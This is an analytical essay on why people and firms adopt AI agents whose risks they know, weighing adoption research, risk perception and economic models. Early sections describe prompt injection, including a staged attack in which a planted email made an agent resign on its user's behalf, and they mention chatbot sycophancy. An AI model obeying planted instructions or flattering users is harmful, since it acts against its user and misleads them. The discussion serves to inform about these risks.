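# Why people and institutions adopt AI tools whose risks they know

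## What it means to accept a bundled risk

A personal AI agent is a program that acts for its user on the user's own accounts. A chatbot can suggest a flight, but an agent can also buy the ticket and put the trip in the calendar. To do such tasks, it has to read the user's email and any web pages the task leads to, and it needs permission to send, buy and delete. This access makes the agent useful, but it also exposes the agent to strangers, since anyone can send an email or put up a web page. The language model inside the agent cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions that an attacker has hidden in this content, so it may follow the attacker's instructions against the user's wishes. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

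OpenAI, which sells such agents, has been fairly frank about the problem. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, December 2025) describes an attack that the company staged on the agent in its web browser, Atlas. An automated attacker sent the user an email telling the agent to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, took the planted text for a genuine instruction, and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks of this type and shipped it, but wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where the task allows. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the firm Aikido Security, went further, telling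 Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that it was reasonable to doubt whether the trade-off made sense for everyday users.

Everyday users adopted Meta's personal agent, Muse, despite a risk the company had disclosed. On September 8, 2026, the day Muse launched, Meta vice president Sheasha (2026) wrote in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the agent is most useful when people connect it to their email and other systems, and that attackers will sometimes reach any such agent through the data it reads. Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, a quarter of them used it daily, mostly for shopping, and their average purchase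 was over $200. Weekly use is a stricter measure of adoption than setting up an account. *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, published by The Information, cited internal data showing that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week as of about October 1, three weeks before Zuckerberg spoke.

OpenAI released its own personal agents, Dots, in September 2026 to subscribers paying $100 a month, and opened them to its $20 plan on December 2 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists Dots as on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations. Dots can now also sign in to websites with passwords the user has stored (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). No user count comparable to Meta's seems to be public.

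Many people still refuse to use personal AI agents. *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 26% of the 1,442 Australian adults surveyed by the research firm Conjointly in October 2026 would consider one and 51% would not. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) covers a survey of 2,026 US adults by the fraud-prevention company SEON. In that survey, 68% reported using an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task, while 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their card even for a purchase they had requested. The 68% is hard to reconcile with Muse's few million weekly users, and many respondents probably counted ordinary chatbots as agents. SEON also sells protection against the fraud it asked about. Still, some people clearly use agents despite their unease. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, the reviewer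 Bhatia (2026) handed email and daily tasks to an agent from the startup Instinct, found it extremely good, and worried about privacy throughout.

People can use a product they distrust, so connecting their email and calendars to Muse doesn't prove that they trust its security. Zuckerberg inferred on the call that they do, according to the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. Some of the 10 million users surely do trust it, and some have never heard of prompt injection, but the behavior that needs explaining is using a product despite distrusting it.

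### Hazards, risks and bundles

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, and a risk is the chance of that harm combined with its severity. An agent's openness to planted instructions is a hazard that may be much the same for everyone who runs the agent, but the risk varies a great deal. A successful attack would do little harm to someone who only lets the agent read restaurant reviews, but could do a lot to someone who has given it a bank login.

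A bundled risk is a hazard that an adopter must accept to get a feature they value, because both come in the same product. "Accept" here means only that the adopter knows of the hazard, at least roughly, and adopts the product. They may disapprove of the hazard or have given it little thought.

Some of the damage may be external harm, meaning harm to someone other than the person or organization that chose the product. If a planted instruction makes an agent forward a year of email to a thief, the user's sister, doctor and clients all lose some privacy, though none of them chose the agent. This makes it harder to judge adopters, since a trade can be sensible for the person who makes it but bad once everyone affected is counted.

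Bundled risks differ in how closely the hazard is tied to the feature. In the loosest case, the seller can remove the hazard without taking away anything users want. The security flaws found in Muse are an example. In November 2026, the security firm NebuSec showed in a laboratory test that a malicious web page could take over Muse. According to NebuSec, as reported in *Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026), Meta had fixed the flaws before the firm published its findings, and no real users were harmed.

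More often a seller or user can reduce the hazard only by giving up some of the feature. In June 2026, OpenAI added an optional setting called Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to stop attackers from stealing data through prompt injection. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* that the setting disables live browsing, agent mode and deep research, a function that compiles long answers from many web pages. ChatGPT can then browse only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date. Milder measures take away less. An agent that asks for confirmation before each purchase is safer, but its user has to stay around to answer, and avoiding that was part of the reason for using an agent.

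In some products, the feature users value is also the hazard. The clearest example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users, which they tend to like. When a chatbot calls a poor business plan brilliant, the same praise pleases and misleads the user, so engineers cannot remove the harmful part without also removing the pleasant one.

It isn't always obvious how to classify a hazard. Prompt injection belongs among those that people can reduce by giving something up. Users want an agent that reads a page and adjusts its behavior to what is on it, and no one yet knows how to build one without leaving some opening for planted orders. Eriksen remarked to Nolan that one could call prompt injection "a feature, not a bug", which would put it beside flattery, but that seems a little too strong, since no user wants an agent that obeys strangers. The hazard would become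 removable if somebody designed a model that kept data and instructions strictly apart.

The classification affects which question to ask. If a hazard is easy to remove and the product still has it, the question is why the seller left it in. If removing it would weaken a feature, the question is how much of that feature users would give up. If users enjoy the hazard itself, as some do with a chatbot's flattery, an honest version is a different product, which they may not want.

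### How people judge risks and take up technology

Two bodies of research bear on these choices, and they grew up largely apart.

The study of risk perception began when the engineer Chauncey Starr asked how much risk a society will accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he used accident statistics to estimate this and concluded that people accept risks from voluntary activities, such as skiing, about a thousand times greater than those from involuntary activities that bring the same benefit. Starr assumed that people find the risks they live with acceptable. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues doubted this, so in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) they asked people directly. Participants rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, pesticides and nuclear power. They also scored each one on nine characteristics, including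 whether exposure is voluntary, whether the exposed person has any control, how new the hazard is, and whether people can think about it calmly or feel dread. Participants wanted the risk to be lower for many of the 30, so they were living with risks they did not find acceptable.

Slovic summarized the results of this approach, which psychologists call psychometric, in *Perception of Risk* (1987). Most of the characteristics can be grouped into two dimensions. One is dread, which combines a feeling of horror with lack of control and the potential for catastrophe. The other is unfamiliarity, which describes hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects, or poorly understood by science. Laypeople's judgments follow these dimensions, especially dread, more closely than they follow expected deaths.

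Personal agents are new, and a successful attack on one may leave no visible trace, which ought to make people wary. But people choose to use them, they have an approve button, and a leaked inbox is less horrifying than a reactor accident. Meta also gave Muse a fluffy, rosy-cheeked mascot, which Osmonbekov describes as a way to warm people up to the idea of an agent. On Slovic's account, making a product feel familiar could lower the risk people see in it without changing the actual risk.

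Researchers who study technology adoption started with benefits rather than risks. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989), Fred Davis proposed that people's use of a system depends largely on whether they believe it will improve their performance at work and take little effort. He tested this on 152 users of four programs, including an email system and a text editor. Perceived usefulness correlated with use much more strongly than perceived ease did (0.63 against 0.45 in the first of two studies). In *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (2003), Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues merged eight competing models into one, which kept expected performance and effort and added social influence and practical support from the organization. The combined model accounted for about 70% of the variation in employees' intention to use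 a system.

Neither model accounts for danger, which is understandable because a text editor could do its user little harm. The omission became harder to justify once people began paying bills online. In *Predicting E-Services Adoption* (2003), Mauricio Featherman and Paul Pavlou added perceived risk as a factor that lowers the intention to adopt. Most later work on adoption also treats risk as something that reduces the appeal a tool already has because it is useful.

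*Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports a small survey of 139 students at one American university, most of them in computing and data programs. The students rated their concern about twelve named risks. They then read about ten AI applications, with no risks named, and rated how risky each seemed and how willing they were to adopt it. Overall, the more risk students saw, the less willing they were. But those who specialized in AI were more worried about the named risks, saw less risk in the applications, and were more willing to adopt them. The evidence is limited because the survey covered one university, used five-point scales, and let students say they were willing without having to adopt anything. Still, the results suggest that a person can be very concerned about a risk in general and fail to count it against a particular product.

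### Putting a price on a feature

Another limit of rating scales is that they can show that a person likes a feature and dislikes a hazard, but not how much of the feature the person would give up to avoid the hazard. Economists measure this trade-off using willingness to pay, the highest price a person would pay for something. But when a product is free, as Meta's Muse is for most consumers, its price doesn't show how much they value it.

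Asking people what something is worth to them yields a stated preference, a choice between hypothetical options. The choice has no real consequence, so they have little reason to think hard about it. If they suspect that their answer will affect a future price, they also have a reason to lie. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak found a way around this in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964). In the version for buyers, the participant names the most they would pay, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is at or below the named figure, the participant buys at the price drawn; otherwise there is no sale.

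Suppose a month of an agent's service is worth $12 to someone. If they say $18, the exaggeration makes a difference only when the draw falls between $12 and $18, and in each of those cases they pay more than the service is worth to them. If they say $8, the understatement matters only for draws between $8 and $12, and each time they miss a bargain. The named figure decides whether they buy and never what they pay, so they can do no better than to name $12. In symbols, let *v* be the true value, *b* the figure named and *f* the probability density of the random price *p*. The expected gain is

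G(b) = ∫₀ᵇ (v − p) f(p) dp, and so G′(b) = (v − b) f(b).

The gain rises with *b* while *b* is below *v* and falls when *b* is above *v*, provided that prices in that range can occur. It is greatest at *b* = *v*.

An experimenter can measure the most someone would pay per month for the agent as sold, and then for a version without the hazard. If the person names $12 and then $15, they value removing the hazard at $3 a month. The reverse experiment finds the smallest payment someone would accept to give up a product they already use. These experiments are incentivized, meaning that real money or goods change hands, so their results deserve more trust than answers to hypothetical questions.

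Price-elicitation methods are not foolproof. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (2014), Timothy Cason and Charles Plott gave participants a card that the experimenters would redeem for two dollars, then used one such method to elicit a selling price. Most participants named the wrong price on their first try, apparently because they mistook the procedure for a more familiar kind of auction. A deeper limit is that the price a person names depends on what they believe. Someone who thinks prompt injection never happens in real life will name the same price for a safe agent and an unsafe one, and the $0 difference will look like indifference to danger.

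### Four explanations

There are four views of why people and organizations adopt tools whose hazards they know about. The first is that they make a reasonable trade, because they understand the hazard well enough and the feature is worth more to them than avoiding it. The second is that they misjudge the risk, either by underestimating the chance or size of the harm or by giving too much weight to immediate benefits. The third is that competition traps them, so that many adopt a tool they wish didn't exist because they would be at a disadvantage if only they went without it. The fourth emphasizes the role of sellers, who decide what is bundled together, what the default settings are, and how hard it is to refuse.

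These views disagree about facts that researchers can check. One is whether adopters judge the risk accurately, and whether they use the product less when a warning corrects them. If people believe a warning and carry on as before, misjudgment becomes a less likely explanation, but they could still be making a reasonable trade or be caught in a trap. To distinguish between those two, researchers have to find out whether people would give up the product if others did too. Default settings offer another test, because people who have weighed the risk should not change their behavior just because a company changed a setting that they can change back. It also matters a good deal whether anyone takes the feature without the hazard when a seller offers it at little cost. The answers may differ between people and between products, and several views can fit the same person. For example, an employee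 may start using an agent because colleagues have, underestimate the chance of an attack, and never open the settings.

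## The view that adopters make a reasonable trade

People ski, ride motorcycles and take well-paid jobs on oil rigs, and nobody assumes they are all ignorant of the danger. Economists usually treat danger as a drawback of a product, to be weighed against its benefits. On this view, someone can reasonably distrust an AI agent and still use it, if they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks. The reviewer who used Instinct's agent for a month while worrying about privacy apparently found it helpful enough to accept the risk. An outsider who would have chosen differently may get less email and so have less need for the help.

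### The break-even rule

The view comes with a simple rule: adopt a tool when its benefit exceeds the probability of harm times the size of the harm. If *B* is the benefit over a month, *p* the chance of a loss in that month and *L* the size of the loss, the rule is to adopt when

B > p × L, or equivalently when p < B / L.

Suppose an agent saves a small business $400 a month in bookkeeping, but a planted instruction could make it lose the business $20,000. The break-even probability is 400/20,000, or 2% a month. If the true chance is 1%, the expected loss is $200 and the business comes out $200 a month ahead on average. If it is 3%, the expected loss is $600 and the owner should decline. The saving should be measured against the next best option. If a safer tool would save $300 a month with no chance of the loss, the risky agent adds only $100, and the break-even probability falls to 0.5%.

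Averages matter less to an owner who cannot survive a bad month. If the chance of a loss is 1% a month, the chance of at least one within a year is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. A company with large reserves can accept that risk, but an owner whom a $20,000 loss would bankrupt should use a larger figure for *L*, because the owner would also lose the business.

A more serious difficulty is that the owner probably doesn't know *p*. A warning that attackers will sometimes get through gives no monthly probability. Defenders of the rule can reply that the owner only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 2%. That helps someone who is confident that it is below 0.5%, but not someone who thinks it could be anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, for whom the expected loss runs from $20 to $1,000. Such an owner can still reduce the possible loss by limiting what the agent can spend. If a $2,000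 limit protects the savings, the break-even probability rises to 20%, and a rough guess is good enough. However, a spending limit doesn't protect against a leaked inbox.

The rule also leaves out harm to others. Suppose the same attack would cost the owner's clients another $30,000. The total loss is then $50,000, and the break-even probability for the owner and clients combined is 0.8%. If the probability of an attack is between 0.8% and 2%, the owner gains by adopting the agent, but the owner and clients as a group lose. Economists who defend adopters' choices can accept this, since economics has a standard remedy, which is to make adopters pay for the harm they do to others.

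### Risks people choose

Starr applied this kind of reasoning to whole societies, arguing that they had reached acceptable balances between the benefits of technology and the deaths it causes through trial, error and correction. If that is right, it is reasonable for people to accept much higher risks in voluntary activities, because they can judge an activity by their own values and stop when it no longer suits them. Installing a personal agent is voluntary in this sense, but the friends and clients whose messages it reads have not chosen the risk, and by Starr's account they would tolerate far less of it.

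Starr's figures, including the thousandfold gap between voluntary and involuntary risks, are much less well supported than the general idea. He also suggested that the risk people accept rises with roughly the third power of the benefit. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reran the analysis on his data. Part of the evidence for the third power was that miners' accident rates rose steeply with their wages. But miners would earn something even for safe work, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted about $2 an hour for that, the relationship became close to a straight line. They found that risk rose with about the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities in general and about the sixth power for involuntary ones, though the second estimate was based on only three usable data points. The two fitted curves crossed, so there was no fixed ratio between voluntary and involuntary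 risk. They still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure were important, and they noted that Starr had attached caveats to his results.

Studies of wages are a better-known way to measure the same trade. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* summarizes work by the economist W. Kip Viscusi and others, who found that American workers facing an extra annual risk of 1 in 100,000 earn about $61 more a year. Dividing $61 by that probability gives $6.1 million per life. This calculation reverses the break-even rule, since the researchers observe the benefit and the probability and infer how large a loss people act as if they face. The wage premium shows that danger has a price in the labor market, though an individual worker may have only a vague idea of the odds.

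### Smokers and rational addicts

Smoking is a harder case for this view, since it kills many of the people who choose it and many of them say they regret it. Viscusi's *Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?* (1990) used a national survey of 3,119 people and found that both smokers and nonsmokers greatly overestimated the risk of lung cancer from smoking. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that people smoke because they underestimate the danger. People who thought the risk was higher were less likely to smoke, which suggests that their beliefs affected what they did. Reason's *Up in Smoke* (1993), a review of Viscusi's book on the subject, stressed that the choice also depends on how much someone enjoys smoking and how strongly they want to avoid illness. If smokers overestimate the danger, correcting their beliefs should make them smoke more. By the same logic, accurate information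 about prompt injection might increase the use of AI agents.

Viscusi and Hakes (2008), in *Risk Beliefs and Smoking Behavior*, found the same overestimation in data from 1997 and 1998, for total mortality and lost years of life as well as lung cancer. People who believed the risks were higher were less likely to start smoking and more likely to quit. But education made people less likely to smoke even though better-educated smokers had lower and more accurate estimates of the danger, so something other than perceived risk must explain its effect.

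Which number people use also matters. Someone who thinks that 30% of smokers and 10% of nonsmokers get lung cancer puts the gap at 20 percentage points and the ratio at three to one. According to research described by AAU, an association of research universities, most Americans overestimate the gap, while the vast majority underestimate the ratio. If the ratio guides their choices, Viscusi's smokers may have underestimated the danger after all. Slovic objected instead that young people who know about cancer may still not foresee their own addiction.

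Two economists had already argued that addicts can foresee it. In the model of Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, a person's enjoyment depends on what they consume now and on a stock of past consumption, which wears off over time. A product is potentially addictive for someone if consuming more today leads them to consume more later. A rational consumer looks ahead to this and counts the future damage as part of the product's "full price". In a simplified case, where *m* is the market price,

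full price = m + h / (r + δ).

Here *h* is the yearly harm that one more unit of use causes at first, δ is the rate at which the effect fades, and *r* is the rate at which the person discounts the future. For example, a consultant might let an agent write every report. If each month of this weakens the consultant's own writing at an initial cost of $60 a year, and the effect fades at 25% a year, then at a discount rate of 5% the hidden cost of each month of use is 60/(0.05 + 0.25), or $200. At a discount rate of 35%, it is 60/(0.35 + 0.25), or $100, so a more impatient consultant has less reason to limit their use of the agent.

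The condition for addiction involves the same quantities. Let *a* measure how much past use adds to the appeal of using the product now, and let *b* measure how steeply the harm gets worse as past use accumulates. A person is potentially addicted when

(r + 2δ) × a > b.

Impatience makes this easier to satisfy, which is why Becker and Murphy expect people who care less about the future to be more prone to harmful addictions. They acknowledge that their concept of rationality is weak, since it lets people discount the future as heavily as they like. But it can explain a good deal of behavior that looks irrational. Strong addictions end abruptly, for example, because using the product now is worth much less to someone who is about to give it up. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both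 will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently exceed the short-term losses. The comparison is rather glib, because the model has no place for the problem with self-control that a smoker describes after trying and failing to quit five times.

The model predicts that smokers, because they look ahead, will cut down when they learn that cigarettes will cost more in the future. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, tested this using birth records from 1989 to 1996, which include whether the mother smoked and how much. They found that smoking fell after states passed cigarette tax increases but before the increases took effect, so smokers do think about the future. However, the evidence also fitted a model they built of people who look ahead but keep failing to carry out their plans to quit, and they could not tell which model was right. The rational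 model implies that a cigarette tax should cover only the harm smokers do to others, whereas the second model implies that it should be at least a dollar a pack higher, to account for the harm they do to themselves.

### A trade with known and unknown odds

The equivalent idea in research on personal data is the privacy calculus, the theory that people disclose information when they expect the benefits to outweigh the risks. Dinev and Hart (2006), in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*, start from the premise that absolute privacy is unattainable, so people give up some of it for outcomes they consider worth the risk. They tested a model of this balance on 369 respondents, setting beliefs about privacy risk against confidence and enticement. The outcome they measured was people's intention to provide personal information, which people may not act on.

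Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, gave 610 online participants a similar choice with money at stake. Each participant chose between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and an AI-personalized basket worth 35 coins (50 coins were worth $1). Choosing the personalized basket meant sharing personal data and accepting a chance that a seller's algorithm would later charge them 30 coins more.

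The experiment had a 2 × 3 design, which combined two levels of information about the odds of the price increase with three causes of the increase. The researchers assigned each participant to one of the six combinations. Half the participants learned that the chance of the increase was 30%, and the others learned only that it was between 10% and 50%. For one group, a leak revealed their preferences about risk, time and sharing money to the algorithm. For another, it revealed their gender, age and income range. A neutral group shared the same demographic data, but the increase came from a random surcharge instead of a leak. Because the money was the same in every group, a difference between the leak groups and the neutral group would indicate that people dislike leaks for reasons beyond the cost.

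Personalization adds 15 coins and the possible loss is 30, so the break-even probability of a loss is 50%. At a known probability of 30%, the personalized basket is worth an average of 35 − 9 = 26 coins, compared with 20 for the standard one. A participant who was given a range of 10 to 50% and assumed the worst would still break even. Anyone who cared only about average earnings should therefore have chosen the personalized basket or, if they assumed a 50% risk, been indifferent.

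When participants knew the odds, about 50% chose personalization, whether the threat was a leak or a surcharge. When the odds were vague, 56% of the neutral group chose it, compared with 42% of those who risked a leak of their preferences and 34% of those who risked a leak of their demographic data. Both leak groups chose it significantly less often than the neutral group, but they did not differ significantly from each other. The neutral groups chose it at similar rates whether the odds were known or vague, so vagueness by itself had no detectable effect.

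The results with known odds are fairly good evidence for the privacy calculus, because people treated a leak much like any other charge of the same size. But each group had only about 100 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Surprisingly, half the participants turned down a favorable bet with at most 60 cents to lose. Erlei and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, but every group had to share data to get the better basket, so some people may have declined because they disliked sharing it.

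Erlei and colleagues suggest that participants in the vague condition assumed the worst about the odds. If someone believes the chance of a leak is close to 50%, personalization earns them almost nothing extra, and a slight dislike of having their trust betrayed is enough to put them off. Participants facing leaks did report stronger feelings of betrayal than those facing the surcharge. On this account, participants were still making a trade, but they based it on pessimistic beliefs rather than the true odds. Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk within Reason*, similarly argued that society often gives too much weight to risks from frontier technologies, whose size is hard to estimate. But they also thought that society makes too little effort to reduce voluntary risks, such as those from cars and diet, and an AI agent falls into both categories. Erlei and colleagues also cite earlier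 privacy experiments suggesting that vagueness makes people less careful.

Participants also bid for a label guaranteeing that there would be no leak in a second round, under the random-price method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised. The neutral group bid to avoid the surcharge instead. The label was worth at most 15 coins, because anyone could avoid the risk for free by taking the standard basket. People who had chosen personalization bid more than people who had refused it, 17.7 coins on average against 13.6. They should have bid less, since their choice implied that the risk bothered them less. Those who knew the odds were 30% faced an average loss of 9 coins and bid 17.3. So the adopters cared a good deal about the risk, but they bid more to remove it than any consistent calculation could justify. Their average bid was worth about 35 cents, which is a poor guide to what people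 would pay for privacy features in an actual product.

For participants who suffered a leak in the first round, the odds of choosing personalization in the second were about six times as high as for others. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may become resigned to leaks. A simpler explanation is that only people who had chosen personalization could suffer a leak, so the difference partly reflects their existing preference for it.

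A small-stakes task like this cannot show how people weigh the loss of their savings or the exposure of their medical records. Participants also had advantages that ordinary adopters lack. They had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could begin, they knew exactly what a leak would cost, they faced the consequences almost immediately, and the label they saw was completely reliable. The leaked data went only to a pricing algorithm, and people might well react more strongly to a stranger reading it. The experiment supports the view that people can make an informed trade when someone gives them the information, but few people who connect an agent to their email have it.

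### Choosing by task

If adopters weigh benefits against risks, they should use AI for some tasks and refuse it for others. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking each about nine tasks from a pool of 45. Respondents rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), if it could do the whole task. Ratings averaged 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. For mental health tasks, 32% of answers were "none", compared with 10% for travel. Many respondents who welcomed an agent's help wanted to keep the final decision. One would let an agent coordinate appointment times but wanted it to ask before confirming any.

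Respondents wanted more automation where they trusted the agent more and where they expected it to save them money, but less where they feared it would make life less fulfilling. Privacy concern did not predict their preferences once Wheeler and colleagues controlled for the other factors. Mental health and personal finance raised equal privacy concern, at 3.32 on a five-point scale, but respondents were considerably more willing to hand over their finances. The privacy calculus suggests a stronger effect. The discrepancy may be partly statistical, because people who worry about their data probably trust the agent less, and a model that already includes trust will then show little separate effect of privacy. Respondents were also only stating preferences and did not have to give an agent access to anything.

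Professionals describe similar distinctions between uses of AI in their own work. Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, interviewed 16 people with experience of AI in medicine, law, journalism or the public sector, some of them researchers who worked closely with practitioners. In law, journalism and the public sector, people often used AI to gather and organize large sets of documents. Lawyers avoided using it to tailor communications to their audience, but people in the other fields used it this way. A public health worker compared AI-written social media posts to an intern's work, useful as a starting point but not ready to publish. Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common such habits are.

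One consideration in the interviews was whether the professional would be liable for a mistake. Liability leads adopters to weigh some of the harm to others, because a lawyer who faces sanctions for an error has a personal reason to care how it harms the client. Someone who lets a personal agent read a friend's messages usually has no reason beyond conscience to consider the harm to the friend.

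## The view that adopters misjudge the risk

Someone can believe Meta's statement that attackers will sometimes reach an agent and still give the danger too little weight when connecting a bank account. Applying the break-even rule takes more than knowing that a hazard exists. Psychologists and economists have found several ways people discount hazards they know about, one of which requires no mistake about the facts.

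### Liking a product makes it seem safer

People usually rate a technology or activity as less risky when they find it more beneficial. In reality, risk and benefit probably tend to rise together, since societies rarely put up with activities that are both dangerous and useless. In *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit* (1994), Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity tended to judge its risks as low and its benefits as high, while those who disliked it did the reverse. Psychologists call this shortcut of judging by feeling the affect heuristic.

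The 1994 study couldn't show that the feeling came first. Participants might have reasoned their way to an overall verdict on, say, pesticides and then given it in answer to both questions. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, ran two experiments to find out. In one, 54 psychology students rated 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, and about half had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.37 across the items under time pressure and −0.12 without it. The sample was small, but the result fits the idea that people fall back on a feeling when they have no time to reason.

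In the other experiment, 213 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. Students who read about nuclear power's good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text didn't cover benefits. Students also rated a technology as less risky after reading a text that praised its benefits. But even when a text changed the rating it was meant to change, the other rating moved as predicted in only 45% of cases and moved the opposite way in 23%.

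Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Praise for a technology's benefits lowered its judged risk by about 0.6 points, and warnings about its risks lowered its judged benefit by about a point. Telling people that a technology had little benefit did not make it seem riskier. Efendic and colleagues note that neither the original experiment nor theirs proves that feelings are the cause, since people may take "risky" to mean "bad". Either way, a seller can make a product seem safer by talking only about how useful it is.

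This is a problem for the break-even rule, which treats benefit and probability as separate estimates. Suppose the small business in the earlier example faces a 3% monthly chance of a loss, which is too high to justify using the agent. If the owner's pleasure at the saving makes the chance feel like 1%, the agent will seem worth using. The owner has counted the saving twice, because it also lowered the estimate of the risk. A similar effect might explain why the AI specialists in Yu, Carroll and Bentley's student survey saw less risk in AI applications than other students did.

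The wording of a risk also affects how people feel about it. *Rational Actors and Rational Fools* (Slovic, 2000) describes an experiment in which clinicians decided whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 41% refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, but only 21% refused when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so. Follow-up studies found that the first wording made people picture violent patients, whereas the second made them picture one person who was unlikely to hurt anyone. A notice that attackers will "sometimes" get through probably doesn't make people picture anything.

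### "It happens" and "it will happen to me"

Optimism bias is people's tendency to think they are less likely to suffer misfortune than others in the same position. Neil Weinstein demonstrated it in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events* (1980), in which college students compared their own chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average they thought they were less likely than their classmates to suffer the bad events and more likely to enjoy the good ones, so at least some of them must have been wrong.

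Slovic used this against Viscusi, whose survey asked how many of 100 smokers would get lung cancer. The average answer was 43, far above the true figure, but a smoker can give that answer and still expect to be one of the other 57. Slovic also doubted that people had any firm number in mind. In a national survey of about 3,500 people, young respondents' average estimate was that 60 of 100 lifelong smokers would die of lung cancer. When they were then asked to estimate deaths from lung cancer alongside heart disease, stroke, car accidents and everything else, their figure for lung cancer fell by more than half. This weakens Viscusi's finding that smokers overestimate the danger, though it doesn't show that they underestimate it.

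An agent's user may know that attackers have hijacked other people's agents but feel confident of spotting a suspicious email in time, even though the user bought the agent to avoid reading every email. Still, people who say their risk is below average aren't necessarily biased. Suppose that 5 users in 100 give their agents access to everything and run a 50% risk of an attack, while the other 95 run a 1% risk. The average risk is then about 3.5%, and those 95 users can correctly say that theirs is lower. To detect optimism bias, researchers have to ask people to compare themselves with others who have given an agent the same access.

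### Harm that builds up slowly

Slovic's main objection to Viscusi is that young smokers may not foresee their own addiction. This matters because smoking does its harm slowly. A pack-a-day smoker lights about 300,000 cigarettes over forty years, and no single one makes much difference. In the national survey, 26% of teenage smokers agreed that someone who starts smoking a pack a day at 16 usually runs no risk at all for the first few years. That belief would do limited harm to people who stopped after a few years, as many young smokers expect to.

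In the University of Michigan's Monitoring the Future study, researchers asked high-school seniors who smoked whether they would still be smoking in five years, then followed them up five to six years later. Among those who smoked a pack a day, 32% predicted that they would not be smoking, but 13% had quit. Among those who smoked one to five cigarettes a day, 60% expected to quit and 30% had, while 44% were smoking more than before. So at least 19% of the heavy smokers and 30% of the light smokers had wrongly predicted that they would stop. Most of the heavy smokers, however, had not predicted that they would stop.

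Slovic puts more weight on what smokers said when they looked back. Almost 80% of adult smokers in the national survey said they had not thought at all about their health when they began, and more than 85% said they would not start again. He calls this a strong repudiation of the model of informed rational choice, but that seems too strong. People who quit easily were no longer smokers, so the survey left them out. A smoker of 50 has also already had the pleasure, while most of the harm is still to come, and so might regret a choice that was reasonable at 20. The Michigan figures are better evidence because the students were forecasting rather than looking back.

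A person might make the same kind of mistake about an AI tool. The consultant who lets an agent write every report may know that unused skills fade, and may plan to start writing again before the loss matters. Whether that plan is realistic depends on how hard it is to give up the agent, which the consultant has not yet tried to do.

### Present bias

Present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now, can lead people to accept a harm that outweighs the benefit, even when they estimate the harm exactly. Suppose using a product brings a benefit of 10 today and a harm of 15 later, and a person gives everything later a weight of 0.6. Today the harm counts for 0.6 × 15 = 9, less than the benefit of 10, so the person accepts. If the same deal had been offered a month in advance, the benefit would also have been in the future and would have counted for only 0.6 × 10 = 6. The harm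 would still have counted for 9, so the person would have refused.

More generally, let *B* be the benefit, *H* the harm and β the weight on everything later. The person accepts on the spot when B > βH, but would agree in advance only when βB > βH, which is the same as B > H. They therefore give in to temptation whenever

βH < B < H.

Someone with present bias may plan to refuse a tool, then adopt it once the benefit is immediate. If they give a later harm of 15 a weight of 0.6, it counts as only 9, so they reverse their plan for any benefit between 9 and 15. The impatient consumers in Becker and Murphy's model never reverse themselves this way, because they discount each additional year at the same rate. A warning about the harm may do little to change the choice of someone with present bias, because they already know how large the harm is.

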